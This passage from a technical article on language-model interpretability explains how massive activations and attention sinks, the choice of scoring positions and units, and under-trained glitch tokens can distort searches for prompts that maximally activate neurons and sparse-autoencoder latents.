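| Ordinary token, every dimension | ±1 | ±1 |
| First token, largest dimension | 3,000 | 57.2 |
| First token, second-largest dimension | 1,500 | 28.6 |
| First token, each other dimension | ±1 | ±0.02 |

The extreme values shrink to a moderate size, but the first token's other values shrink by the same factor and almost disappear. Two first tokens with these extreme values have a cosine similarity of more than 0.999, even if they differ in all of the other 4,094 dimensions. Sun and colleagues observed this collapse in Llama 2 7B. The tokens that later became extreme had varied vectors before the amplifying block, but their cosine similarities with one another approached 1 after it.

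Attention heads take this normalized vector as input. A head computes a key for each position and a query for the position that is gathering information, then gives more weight to positions whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. Because the first token's normalized vector hardly changes from one text to another, neither does its key, so the model can learn queries that match this key on any text. Sun and colleagues found that in some heads, typical queries are closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, which makes the first token an attention sink. In other heads, queries are not consistently closer to the fixed key, and attention depends on the content of the text.

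An attention sink is useful when a head has no relevant token to attend to, because the head's attention weights must still sum to one. The first token can serve as the sink because every later position can attend to it. On Li's test passages, which all had a beginning-of-sequence token, the first token received an average of 55% of the attention in GPT-2, 64% in Pythia-410m and 68% in Llama-3-8B.

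### Whether sinks depend on massive activations

This account implies that massive activations cause attention sinks, as Shi and colleagues argue. In Qwen3-4B, they saw strong sinks in the layers after the first token's values jumped. They zeroed the dimensions with the largest normalization weights in the first token's input to each later attention block. This weakened the sink without removing it. Zeroing between 10% and 70% of the dimensions slightly improved a fine-tuned model's average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4% to between 64.6% and 64.9%. Zeroing all of them reduced it to 37.9%.

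Li intervened on the massive activations by holding the three largest dimensions at zero or at their median throughout the model. In Llama-3-8B, attention to the first token fell from 68% to 5%, and the freed attention spread over many positions. Attention to the first token did not change in GPT-2, and it rose to 71% in Pythia-410m. The intervention damaged all three models badly, while doing the same to random dimensions had little effect. The sink in Llama-3-8B therefore depends on three dimensions, but something else sustains it in the other two models. Li attributes the difference to how the models normalize vectors and encode position. This is plausible but still a guess, because Li tested only one model of the newer design and used eight passages. Smaller massive activations, which Li left alone, may also have been enough to keep the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia.

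The opposing evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained variants of their seven-billion-parameter model, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token passage received more than 30% of its attention on average. In the table, lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
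|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each dimension in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on positions from 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the massive activations shrink or disappear, but the sinks remain. In the last row, where the model never has to predict text from a short context, the sinks mostly disappear and the massive activations grow to ten times their usual size. Perplexity hardly changes. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together because of the standard pre-norm design, and that neither requires the other.

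*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that attention sinks cause massive activations during training, rather than the other way around. A token that many later tokens attend to also collects gradients from all of them. Normalization divides the gradient by the size of the vector it passes through, so a very large vector protects the token from these accumulated gradients. The paper tests this explanation with V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients flowing back to the sink. Models trained with V-scale kept their sinks but had much smaller massive activations. McClendon and colleagues found support for the protective effect. When they removed large dimensions one at a time, the gradient at the sink rose as the vector's overall size fell, in the proportion the theory predicts.

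Much of this disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. An existing model such as Llama-3-8B may use massive activations to create its attention sinks, although a model trained differently creates them another way. During training, the model may have developed large values because they helped create sinks. A map of where attention goes does not reliably locate massive activations, so anyone interpreting a model needs to check the values in the residual stream separately.

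### Gated and hybrid models

Some designs give a head another way to do nothing. Mingjie Sun's group found in 2024 that massive activations do not form if the attention block has its own learned bias terms, which serve the same function. A newer solution is a gate that can shrink a head's output by multiplying it by a number computed from the current vector. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a gate on each head reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. The gate has to respond to the text. With a fixed gate for each head, 41.3% of heads still had a sink and the largest activation was 1,884. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that gating reduces both effects in Pythia-410M.

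In hybrid models such as Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, massive activations rise and fall through the middle layers instead of staying level. These models use full attention, the ordinary kind, in some layers and linear attention in most. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations peak directly before each full-attention layer and that an update of opposite sign largely cancels them soon afterwards.

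They checked this on 500 passages with ten hybrid models, covering five kinds of linear attention at two sizes. Each model had one full-attention layer in every twelve. In at least 99.4% of cases, the largest value in a stretch of linear-attention layers was in the last layer before full attention. When they trained small models with the full-attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with it.

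Activations drop less between peaks when more of the layers use full attention. In one family of hybrids with 1.3 billion parameters, activations in the layers between two peaks were on average 18% of the lower peak's height when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% with one in six, and 78% with one in three. The same arrangement of peaks appeared in 12 public models with between 1.2 billion and 397 billion parameters. Gates made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them. Qwen3.5 has gates on its full-attention layers and still shows the peaks.

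The models depend on their massive activations. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest values of the first token at the input to each full-attention layer, average accuracy across six models and ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Deleting four random values in two of these models made little difference. Removing the massive activations from a hybrid therefore changes the model being studied. But the choice of layer matters more than in an ordinary transformer. When few layers use full attention, the same kind of target may be badly exposed to these activations in the layer before full attention and hardly exposed a few layers later.

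### How this distorts a neuron's score and a latent's

A neuron in a feed-forward block reads the normalized vector. A latent of a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream usually reads the raw one, as does a target defined by a dot product with a direction. The invented values in the table above show how much this matters. Suppose that a neuron and a latent have the same input weight vector of length 1, that each of its 4,096 weights is $1/64$ or $-1/64$, and that both weights on the extreme dimensions are positive.

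For the latent, those two dimensions contribute

$$\frac{3000 + 1500}{64} \approx 70$$

at the first position. At an ordinary position, where the values of 1 and −1 mostly cancel, the reading is typically about 1 in size. If the text contains the latent's own feature at a strength of 8, the reading there is about 8. A search that takes the highest value at any position will therefore report 70 for almost every prompt. Adding the pattern that the latent really detects would not change the score at all.

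For the neuron, the same two dimensions contribute only

$$\frac{57.2 + 28.6}{64} \approx 1.3,$$

which is about as large as its reading for an ordinary token with no relevant content. Normalization gives every position a vector of the same length, so the first position stands out only if the neuron's weights point along the fixed direction of the massive activation. A neuron with a weight of 0.5 on the largest dimension would get $0.5 \times 57.2 \approx 29$ from that dimension at the first position, and 0.5 at most from it at an ordinary one. This neuron does respond to being at the start of a text, and its dataset examples would show the same thing. The mistake would be to explain its score by the words in the optimized prompt.

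The general point about neurons is well supported, since McClendon and colleagues note that later blocks depend far more on a vector's direction than on its size. The conclusion about latents is an inference from how their activations are computed. A real autoencoder trained on first-position vectors might learn weights that avoid the extreme dimensions, or devote a few latents to them. An autoencoder that normalizes its input is affected by a vector's size in the same limited way as the neuron.

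When the score comes from the first position, most of the prompt cannot affect it. In a twelve-token prompt, the first token cannot attend to the other eleven, so changing them does not change its vector. The gradient at those positions is exactly zero, and they keep their random starting tokens unless a fluency penalty favors changing them. If the model puts a beginning-of-sequence token first and the score includes it, even the prompt's first token has no influence. The final prompt then looks like random tokens around a real pattern, although it contains no pattern.

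The activation ratio can hide the problem or make it look like a success. If both the search and the corpus scan include the first position, the invented latent scores about 70 in each, and the ratio is close to 1. If the scan leaves out the first position but the search doesn't, the ratio is $70/8$, or nearly 9. Researchers can prevent this by masking the affected positions or rescaling the score, if they treat the optimized text and the dataset examples the same way.

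## Choosing the position and the units of the score

Whether an extreme activation can produce the top result of a search depends on which positions are scored and in what units. Excluding a position also discards any real pattern there. Changing the units keeps every position but can reduce the advantage of a very long vector.

### The last token, the maximum or the mean

Cardoso and colleagues score a latent by its value at the last position of the prompt. In a ten-token prompt, this excludes the first token's massive activations, while the last token can still use information from all the earlier tokens. Massive activations can still affect the score when ADAPT's beam search starts from single-token prompts, where the last position is also the first unless a beginning-of-sequence token precedes it. In some models, a full stop at the end of the prompt can have massive activations too. Scoring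 the last position also forces the search to put the triggering word there, and it cannot distinguish a latent that fires once from one that stays active for a whole paragraph.

Graham and colleagues mainly score a text by the highest value at any position. This finds the pattern wherever it occurs, and it matches the dataset examples on Neuronpedia, which are the passages with the highest activations. However, a single bad position can decide the whole score.

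Taking the mean over all positions dilutes the contributions of the first token and the real pattern equally. The invented latent from the previous section has an activation of 70 at the first position and 8 on the pattern it detects. In a 36-token prompt, the length Graham and colleagues used, the first position adds $70/36 \approx 1.9$ to the mean, and one occurrence of the pattern adds $8/36 \approx 0.2$. The score is still mostly an artifact, but the first position contributes nearly the same amount to every prompt, and adding the pattern now raises the score, which it didn't under the maximum. The search can still go wrong if it finds other tokens with massive activations, because a full stop with an activation of 70 adds more to the mean than eight occurrences of the pattern do.

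The mean activation across tokens suits latents that respond to a property of a whole passage, such as being in French. It is also a sum of contributions from each token, and EPO-Inpainting uses these contributions to decide which tokens to keep.

### Leaving positions out

The simplest precaution is to put a beginning-of-sequence token before the prompt and exclude it from the score. The extreme activations then mostly fall on a token that the search cannot change. How well this works depends on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures the share of variance in the residual stream along its first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most. Massive activations make this share very large. Leaving out the first position reduced it from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where extreme vectors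 also occur at other positions.

If the model runs without a beginning-of-sequence token, a mask that skips only special tokens will not exclude the first position, so the prompt's first word, with its massive activations, will count toward the score.

Some researchers leave out many more positions. To study reconstruction errors, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses passages of 1,024 tokens and keeps only the activations after position 200. The reason is a finding by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. In these autoencoders, reconstruction error is close to zero at the first few tokens and then rises quickly, even with special tokens excluded. For autoencoders on the residual stream, it levels off only gradually.

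Position matters when comparing search results with dataset examples, because a twelve-token prompt lies entirely in the unusual early stretch, while the best dataset example may come from the middle of a long document. The search cannot discard 200 positions from such a short prompt, but a researcher could put a fixed, neutral passage before it. Each forward pass would then take longer, and the result might depend on the passage.

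Chat models need a mask that covers more tokens. Lieberum and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and they excluded the fixed text that marks the start of the user's message. The vectors at those tokens are much longer than usual and are the same in every document.

A mask based on vector length, or norm, excludes any position whose vector is longer than some multiple of the median, so it catches extreme activations wherever they occur. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, removed such vectors from their training data but did not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median on these models. Each removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested, so very few vectors there are between 5 and 20 times the median length. The exact cutoff therefore hardly matters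 for ordinary text.

The lower cutoff is safer for a search, because an optimizer might find an unusual token whose norm falls just below a higher cutoff. But it also removes some real activations. For example, if a latent detects full stops and some full stops have massive activations, the mask hides the latent's activations on those full stops, which the researcher wants to see.

### Special tokens in autoencoder training

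A latent's value at a special token means little if the autoencoder never trained on such tokens. Lieberum and colleagues excluded beginning-of-sequence tokens, end-of-sequence tokens and padding (filler that makes texts equally long) when they trained and evaluated the Gemma Scope autoencoders. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also leaves out the Gemma 2 2B activations at the beginning-of-sequence token it puts before each document.

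A Gemma Scope latent still produces a number at the beginning-of-sequence token, because its encoder is a formula that accepts any vector. The formula is

$$a = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad z = w\cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the latent's encoder weights and bias, and $\theta$ is a positive threshold that the autoencoder learns separately for each latent. On ordinary tokens, training discourages a latent from firing unnecessarily, because this worsens the reconstruction or increases the number of active latents. At the excluded tokens, there is no such pressure.

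The thresholds are also suited to vectors of ordinary length. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the training vectors by one fixed number to make their average squared length 1, then built this factor into the finished weights. This scaling doesn't make an unusually long vector any shorter relative to the others. A vector 60 times the usual length could therefore exceed the thresholds of many latents even if it aligned with them only slightly and by accident. This is an inference from the training method, but it is a strong reason to exclude the beginning-of-sequence token from the score, along with the first word of any prompt that lacks one.

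Including these tokens in training causes a different problem, because some latents then fire almost only at the beginning-of-sequence token. Delisle and Tan kept the special tokens when they trained their own autoencoders on ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 62 such latents, only 3% of which recurred when training started from a different random seed. Searching for text that activates one of these latents will turn up little or nothing beyond the start of the sequence.

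Other latents may be inactive at the same position. These autoencoders allow at most 64 latents to be active at once. At tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 were partly aligned with the first principal component and helped to reconstruct it. That leaves room for only about one other latent, so a latent for ordinary content probably has an activation of zero at these positions rather than a huge one.

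OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 avoid much of this because they centre and normalize each token's vector separately before encoding it. A researcher therefore needs to check how an autoencoder prepares its input.

### Dot products and cosine similarity

Suppose that at an ordinary token, the residual stream has a norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.5 with the target direction. At an attention sink, it has a norm of 3,000 and a cosine of only 0.02. The raw dot product with a direction of length 1 is the norm times the cosine:

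$$50 \times 0.5 = 25, \qquad 3{,}000 \times 0.02 = 60.$$

The sink scores higher even though its vector is almost perpendicular to the target. Its norm is 3,000, so any cosine above $25/3{,}000 \approx 0.008$ gives it a score above 25. Random directions in Pythia-12B typically have a cosine of 0.014, so a sink can outscore a strong example of the real pattern by chance.

The table gives the same two vectors in other units, for a latent with an assumed bias of −10 and threshold of 5. The ratio and z-score use the raw dot product. For the ratio, the best dataset example is assumed to score 20. For the z-score, random prompts are assumed to have a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.

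| Score | Ordinary token | Attention sink |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 25 | 60 |
| Latent's activation, with bias and threshold | 15 | 50 |
| Activation ratio | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Z-score | 5.0 | 13.75 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Only the cosine reverses the order. The bias and threshold remove weak readings, but they subtract or compare against a fixed amount, which makes no difference to a value of 60. Below the threshold, the activation and its gradient are both zero, so a search that starts from random tokens may have no gradient to follow. One solution is to maximize $z$, the value before the threshold, and report the real activation at the end.

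Dividing by the norm loses information about how strongly the model represents the feature. If the ordinary token's vector gains an unrelated feature with a strength of 75, perpendicular to the rest of the vector, its norm rises from 50 to about 90 and its cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.28, although the dot product with the target is still 25. A search that maximizes the cosine therefore favors text with little other content, even if the target is weak. A vector with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.6 would score higher than the ordinary token, but its dot product is only 6, so the latent, with its bias of −10, would not fire.

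Cosine similarity also fails when the target has a large weight on one of the extreme dimensions. In the previous section's invented example, the first token has a cosine of 0.89 with its largest dimension. If the target has a weight of 0.6 on that dimension, its cosine with the first token is about 0.54, which is higher than the ordinary token's 0.5. Delisle and Tan cite earlier evidence that a few dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between language models' word vectors.

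They also suggest a way to identify the latents in an existing autoencoder that reconstruct massive activations. They compare each latent's output direction with the first principal component and set aside those with a squared cosine of at least 0.01, which removes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the active latents. This check is useful before a search, but it cannot guarantee a safe target. The threshold is equivalent to a cosine of 0.1, and the sink in the example gets the highest score with a cosine of only 0.02.

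Another option is to remove the first principal component from the vector itself. If $p$ is that direction, with length 1, and $\bar{h}$ is the mean vector, the researcher scores

$$v\cdot\left[(h-\bar{h}) - \big(p\cdot(h-\bar{h})\big)\,p\right].$$

Delisle and Tan trained new autoencoders with this subtraction, which reduced the unexplained variance in the rest of the vector by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. In a search, the subtraction would keep every position and most of the information about strength, but it would also hide any part of the target that lies along $p$. It is better suited to a target that is simply a direction than to a latent from an existing autoencoder, because that autoencoder learned its weights from complete vectors.

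Changing the units of the score also changes how strongly a fluency penalty acts. Thompson and colleagues chose their values of $\lambda$ for targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy, and they warn that other targets need different settings or rescaling. For example, if a swap raises the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 at a norm of 50, a search on the dot product with $\lambda = 1$ will accept up to 10 extra nats per token, so the penalty has almost no effect. With the same $\lambda$, a search on the cosine will accept only 0.2 extra nats per token, so the penalty overwhelms the target.

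### Standardizing each dimension

When Thompson and colleagues searched for text that aligned the residual stream with random directions in Pythia-12B, they first standardized each dimension. They subtracted its mean $\mu_k$ and divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$f(t) = \sum_k v_k\,\frac{x_k(t)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Standardizing each dimension by its mean and standard deviation keeps dimensions with large typical variation from dominating the sum. How well this controls massive activations depends on which positions are used to compute the mean and standard deviation.

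Suppose one dimension is 3,000 at first positions and 1 or −1 elsewhere, and first positions make up a share $q$ of the data. The dimension's standardized value at a first position is then about $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. The last column shows how much this value contributes to the score when the target has a weight of 0.014 on the dimension, which is typical for a random direction in Pythia-12B. For comparison, the score from an ordinary token's whole standardized vector typically has an absolute value of about 1.

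| Data for the mean and standard deviation | Standardized value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of 12 tokens | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| Passages of 1,024 tokens | 32 | 0.45 |
| First positions left out | 3,000 | 42 |

If the search scores the first positions, leaving them out of the statistics that set the score's units makes the artifact far worse. Leaving them out is usually a sensible precaution, but here the researcher has to exclude them from both the statistics and the search, or from neither.

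Standardization also changes the direction being studied, because the standardized score equals a raw dot product with a vector whose entries are $v_k/\sigma_k$, minus a constant. This makes little difference for a random direction, since the choice of $v$ was arbitrary, but if $v$ is a latent or another direction with a known meaning, the search targets a different direction from the intended one.

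### Scores for comparing targets

Thompson and colleagues found that some random directions are much easier to align with than others. To compare them, they measured each direction's alignment on 1,024 prompts of random tokens and converted the result of the search into a z-score:

$$z = \frac{a-\mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}},$$

where $a$ is the alignment, and $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are its mean and standard deviation on the random prompts. They did this for 50 directions in each of seven layers. Without a limit on fluency, EPO reached higher z-scores than either the random prompts or a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. Its scores were lowest in the middle layers.

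For any one target, the z-score subtracts a fixed number and divides by another, so without a fluency penalty it can't change which prompt scores highest. But it can help us detect an artifact that the activation ratio doesn't show. For example, the latent discussed earlier has an activation of about 70 at the first position of any text. If random prompts average 70 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an optimized prompt that scores 71 has a z-score of 2. Random text can easily score that high, so the search has found almost nothing. This test works only if the random prompts include the same positions as the optimized one.

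The z-score is less useful for sparse latents. The rarest ones in Graham and colleagues' benchmark fire on about one token in 100,000. If they fire as rarely on random text, a sample of 1,024 prompts of 12 tokens each has only a 12% chance of including an activation, so the standard deviation will usually be zero and the z-score undefined.

The activation ratio avoids this by comparing the optimized prompt with text on which the latent does fire. But the ratio depends on the corpus, since a larger scan may find an example that activates the latent more strongly, and it becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero.

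### Maximum and mean scores in ContextBench

Graham and colleagues compared the maximum and the mean as targets on 102 Gemma Scope latents, normalizing the scores in each case using dataset examples. With the maximum, EPO's prompts averaged about three times the best dataset activation. With the mean, the normalized scores averaged about 18, with a median of about 4 and a largest value of about 650.

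Those averages come from different selections of prompts, as the table shows. The fluency range is the band of cross-entropy that the benchmark accepts.

| Score | Prompts included | Average | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | All in the fluency range | 3.11 | – | 27.3 |
| Maximum | All | 3.33 | – | 27.3 |
| Mean | Best for each latent in the fluency range | 17.57 | 4.14 | 650.9 |
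| Mean | All | 6.05 | 0.81 | 650.9 |

Over all prompts, the two figures are 3.33 and 6.05. With the mean as the score, the typical prompt scored below the dataset reference. A few huge values raise the average. For the best prompts for each of 94 latents, removing only the largest value would lower the average from 17.6 to 10.8.

The huge values may come from small denominators, since Graham and colleagues note that dataset examples often have low mean activations. Suppose a latent reaches 20 on one token of a 100-token passage and zero elsewhere, so its mean is 0.2. An optimized 36-token prompt that reaches 20 on six tokens and zero elsewhere has a mean of 3.3. The ratio of the means is nearly 17, although the peak activation is the same in both texts.

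Some reported values also suggest a measurement problem. Normalized scores for EPO fell as low as −182 with the mean and −4.2 with the maximum, but a Gemma Scope latent's activation is never negative after the threshold. Dataset examples scored as high as 35 with the maximum and 38 with the mean, although scores divided by the best example's value should never exceed 1 for these examples. At least some scores must therefore use values from before the threshold, or a denominator that does not match the numerator. Before the threshold, positive and negative values can nearly cancel in the mean, which would make the denominator very small.

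First-position effects are another possible explanation. An extreme value at the first position, if included in the score, adds more to the mean of a short prompt than to the mean of a longer dataset passage. Including that position only in the optimized prompt's score would also inflate the ratio. Massive activations are less dominant in Gemma than in many other models, but still dominant enough to affect a raw score. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounts for 78% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

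With the mean as the score, the largest value in the best-prompt results is between 622 and 651 for each of EPO, its two variants and GCG. This suggests that all four values come from the same unusual latent, but either explanation could account for it. Graham and colleagues did not trace the cause, but they concluded that the mean worked worse than the maximum, partly because Neuronpedia selects its examples by their maximum activation. Printing the denominator and the activation at every position for the few latents with the largest ratios would help to tell the two explanations apart.

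## Choosing which tokens the search may use

Even with a well-chosen score, the search can put any token in the vocabulary into the prompt, including tokens that barely appeared in the model's training data and tokens that never occur when ordinary text is tokenized. Researchers can ban such tokens before the search starts. A ban helps more when the search would otherwise choose these tokens often, but every ban also excludes some text that a feature might respond to.

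### How under-trained tokens arise

Developers train the tokenizer before the model, usually by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Developers then train the model, often on different text. If a string was common in the tokenizer's sample but rare or absent in the model's training data, its token is under-trained.

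*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced some of these tokens to single documents. Several long tokens of run-together Latin filler text in StarCoder2, a code model, all come from one document about the maximum length of a Java variable name. One source file for a word game, with solutions sorted by dialect, produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch".

BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens from which it builds longer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary includes " TheNitromeFan", a username, and " TheNitrome", from which BPE built it. The tokenizer rarely uses the shorter token, because " TheNitrome" is nearly always followed by "Fan" in text and so becomes part of the longer token.

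### The discovery in 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across these tokens while developing a search for prompts that make a chosen completion likely. The search used gradient descent to adjust embeddings while keeping them close to real tokens. They also clustered the GPT embeddings to see whether tokens with related meanings lie near one another, and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster.

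Rumbelow and Watkins expected to find typical members of the clusters, but the same few odd strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and these rarely belonged to the cluster being searched. Many of these tokens had embeddings among the closest to the average of all 50,257, not the shortest embeddings, as the researchers had first guessed. They had no good explanation for this.

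When researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." The researchers then asked that older model to repeat every token in the vocabulary and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that seemed to cause trouble, which left 374 tokens. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group were mostly ordinary word fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty".

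Many of the strings looked like text from online shops' internal systems, Reddit threads and game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer's data had included such sources, which were missing from the model's more carefully selected data. They found the tokens through the clusters and did not report that their search repeatedly selected them, so this is not evidence that optimizers tend to select under-trained tokens.

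### Detecting them from the weights

Land and Bartolo based a detection method on this explanation. A language model has two vectors for each token. The input embedding represents the token when the model reads it, and the output embedding, or unembedding, determines how strongly the model predicts it. Some models tie the two, meaning they use the same vector for both.

If a model does not tie its input and output embeddings, a token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the training text. Otherwise, only weight decay changes it, slowly shrinking it towards zero. Without weight decay on the embeddings, it keeps its starting value, which is usually small. The length of the input embedding is therefore the first indicator of whether a token occurred in training.

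Output embeddings change at every training step, because the model has to lower the probability of every token that does not come next. Tokens that never come next receive nearly the same push each time, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their output embeddings $o_i$:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R} o_i.$$

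The second indicator is each token's cosine distance from this average,

$$1 - \frac{o_i\cdot u}{\lVert o_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A small distance suggests that a token is under-trained. They use the distance for models with tied embeddings and the length for the others. Subtracting the mean embedding or removing the first principal component beforehand did not consistently improve the results.

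An indicator only ranks tokens by how likely they are to be under-trained, so Land and Bartolo test the top 2% on the model itself. They use three prompts, each with a repetitive pattern that the token should continue, such as a device that always returns its input. They count a token as confirmed under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose developers provided counts of each token in its training data. The indicators followed these counts over ten orders of magnitude. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2% confirmed 175 (178 in their summary of all models), or about 92% as many.

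| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
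| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Two pairs of models in the table support the idea that confirmed tokens come from a mismatch between tokenizer and training data. Pythia and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has more than ten times as many confirmed tokens. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. The test confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

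The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but their counts of under-trained tokens differ by a factor of four, so a researcher needs a separate list for each model. The low count for Pythia-12B also suggests that under-trained tokens play little part in Thompson and colleagues' garbled prompts for Pythia 6.7B, a model in the same family. These tokens are more likely to affect searches on Gemma.

### Later detection and repair

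*GlitchMiner* (AAAI 2026) searches for glitch tokens by asking the model to repeat a token and measuring the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the model is uncertain. It then uses the gradient to estimate the entropy for that token's 32 nearest neighbors in embedding space. It measures the actual entropy of the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest value. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts.

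On ten models, *GlitchMiner* found an average of 980 glitch tokens in its first 2,000 attempts, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking and 93 for GlitchHunter, an earlier method that looks for clusters of embeddings. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, *GlitchMiner* found 1,019. But Land and Bartolo's ranking found more than *GlitchMiner* in the first 1,000 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B (664 against 568) and slightly more in the first 2,000 on Qwen2.5 7B. The ranking also needs no gradients, so it remains a good choice for someone who only wants a list of tokens to ban.

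*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tries to repair glitch tokens without changing the model. It cites user reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The simplest repair is to delete the BPE rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer splits the string into smaller pieces. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose, because longer tokens depend on the same rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on that word.

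*GlitchPatch* replaces each glitch token separately, without changing the tokenizer. It looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same string, ranks them using an estimate of token reliability that takes little compute, and tests the top eight on the model. A replacement must also pass a separate set of prompts. Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens, while three earlier repairs, which all intervene inside the model, fixed 70.7%, 58.4% and 24.6%. No normal token got worse, because *GlitchPatch* changes only the tokens on its list.

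These figures are based on a much broader definition of a glitch token than Land and Bartolo's. A token qualifies if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary does. Between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens fail only the counting task, which is weak evidence about whether the model saw them in training.

### Why a search might choose them

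GCG and EPO shortlist a token $b$ by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient, which comes from the first-order estimate:

$$e_b\cdot g = \lVert e_b\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. An embedding can therefore rank highly because it is long or because it points along the gradient.

Suppose the cosines follow a bell curve around zero. A shortlist of 512 from about 50,000 tokens is the top 1%, so a token whose embedding has ordinary length needs a cosine about 2.3 standard deviations above zero to make the shortlist. A token whose embedding is twice as long needs only half that cosine, which raises its chance from 1% to about 12%. A token whose embedding is a tenth of the ordinary length needs 23 standard deviations, which practically never happens by chance. Under-trained tokens with very short embeddings therefore land in the middle of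 the ranking, and the search doesn't try them.

They can do better if ordinary embeddings share a large component. In the invented example below, the dot products of ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1, and their average varies.

| Average dot product | Needed for the shortlist | Embedding near zero | Embedding near the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.7 | 0 (shortlisted) | −3 (left out) |
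| 0 | 2.3 | 0 (left out) | 0 (left out) |
| 3 | 5.3 | 0 (left out) | 3 (left out) |

In the first row, the near-zero embedding gains because it lacks the common component, which points against the gradient. Rumbelow and Watkins found tokens near the average embedding, and these gain nothing in any row.

The estimated gain in the first row may also not be real. Each block of the model normalizes its input, so the first block scales a very short embedding up to the same length as any other. The block then operates on whatever direction the tiny vector happens to have, and the effect of this can be measured only by running the forward pass, not from the estimate.

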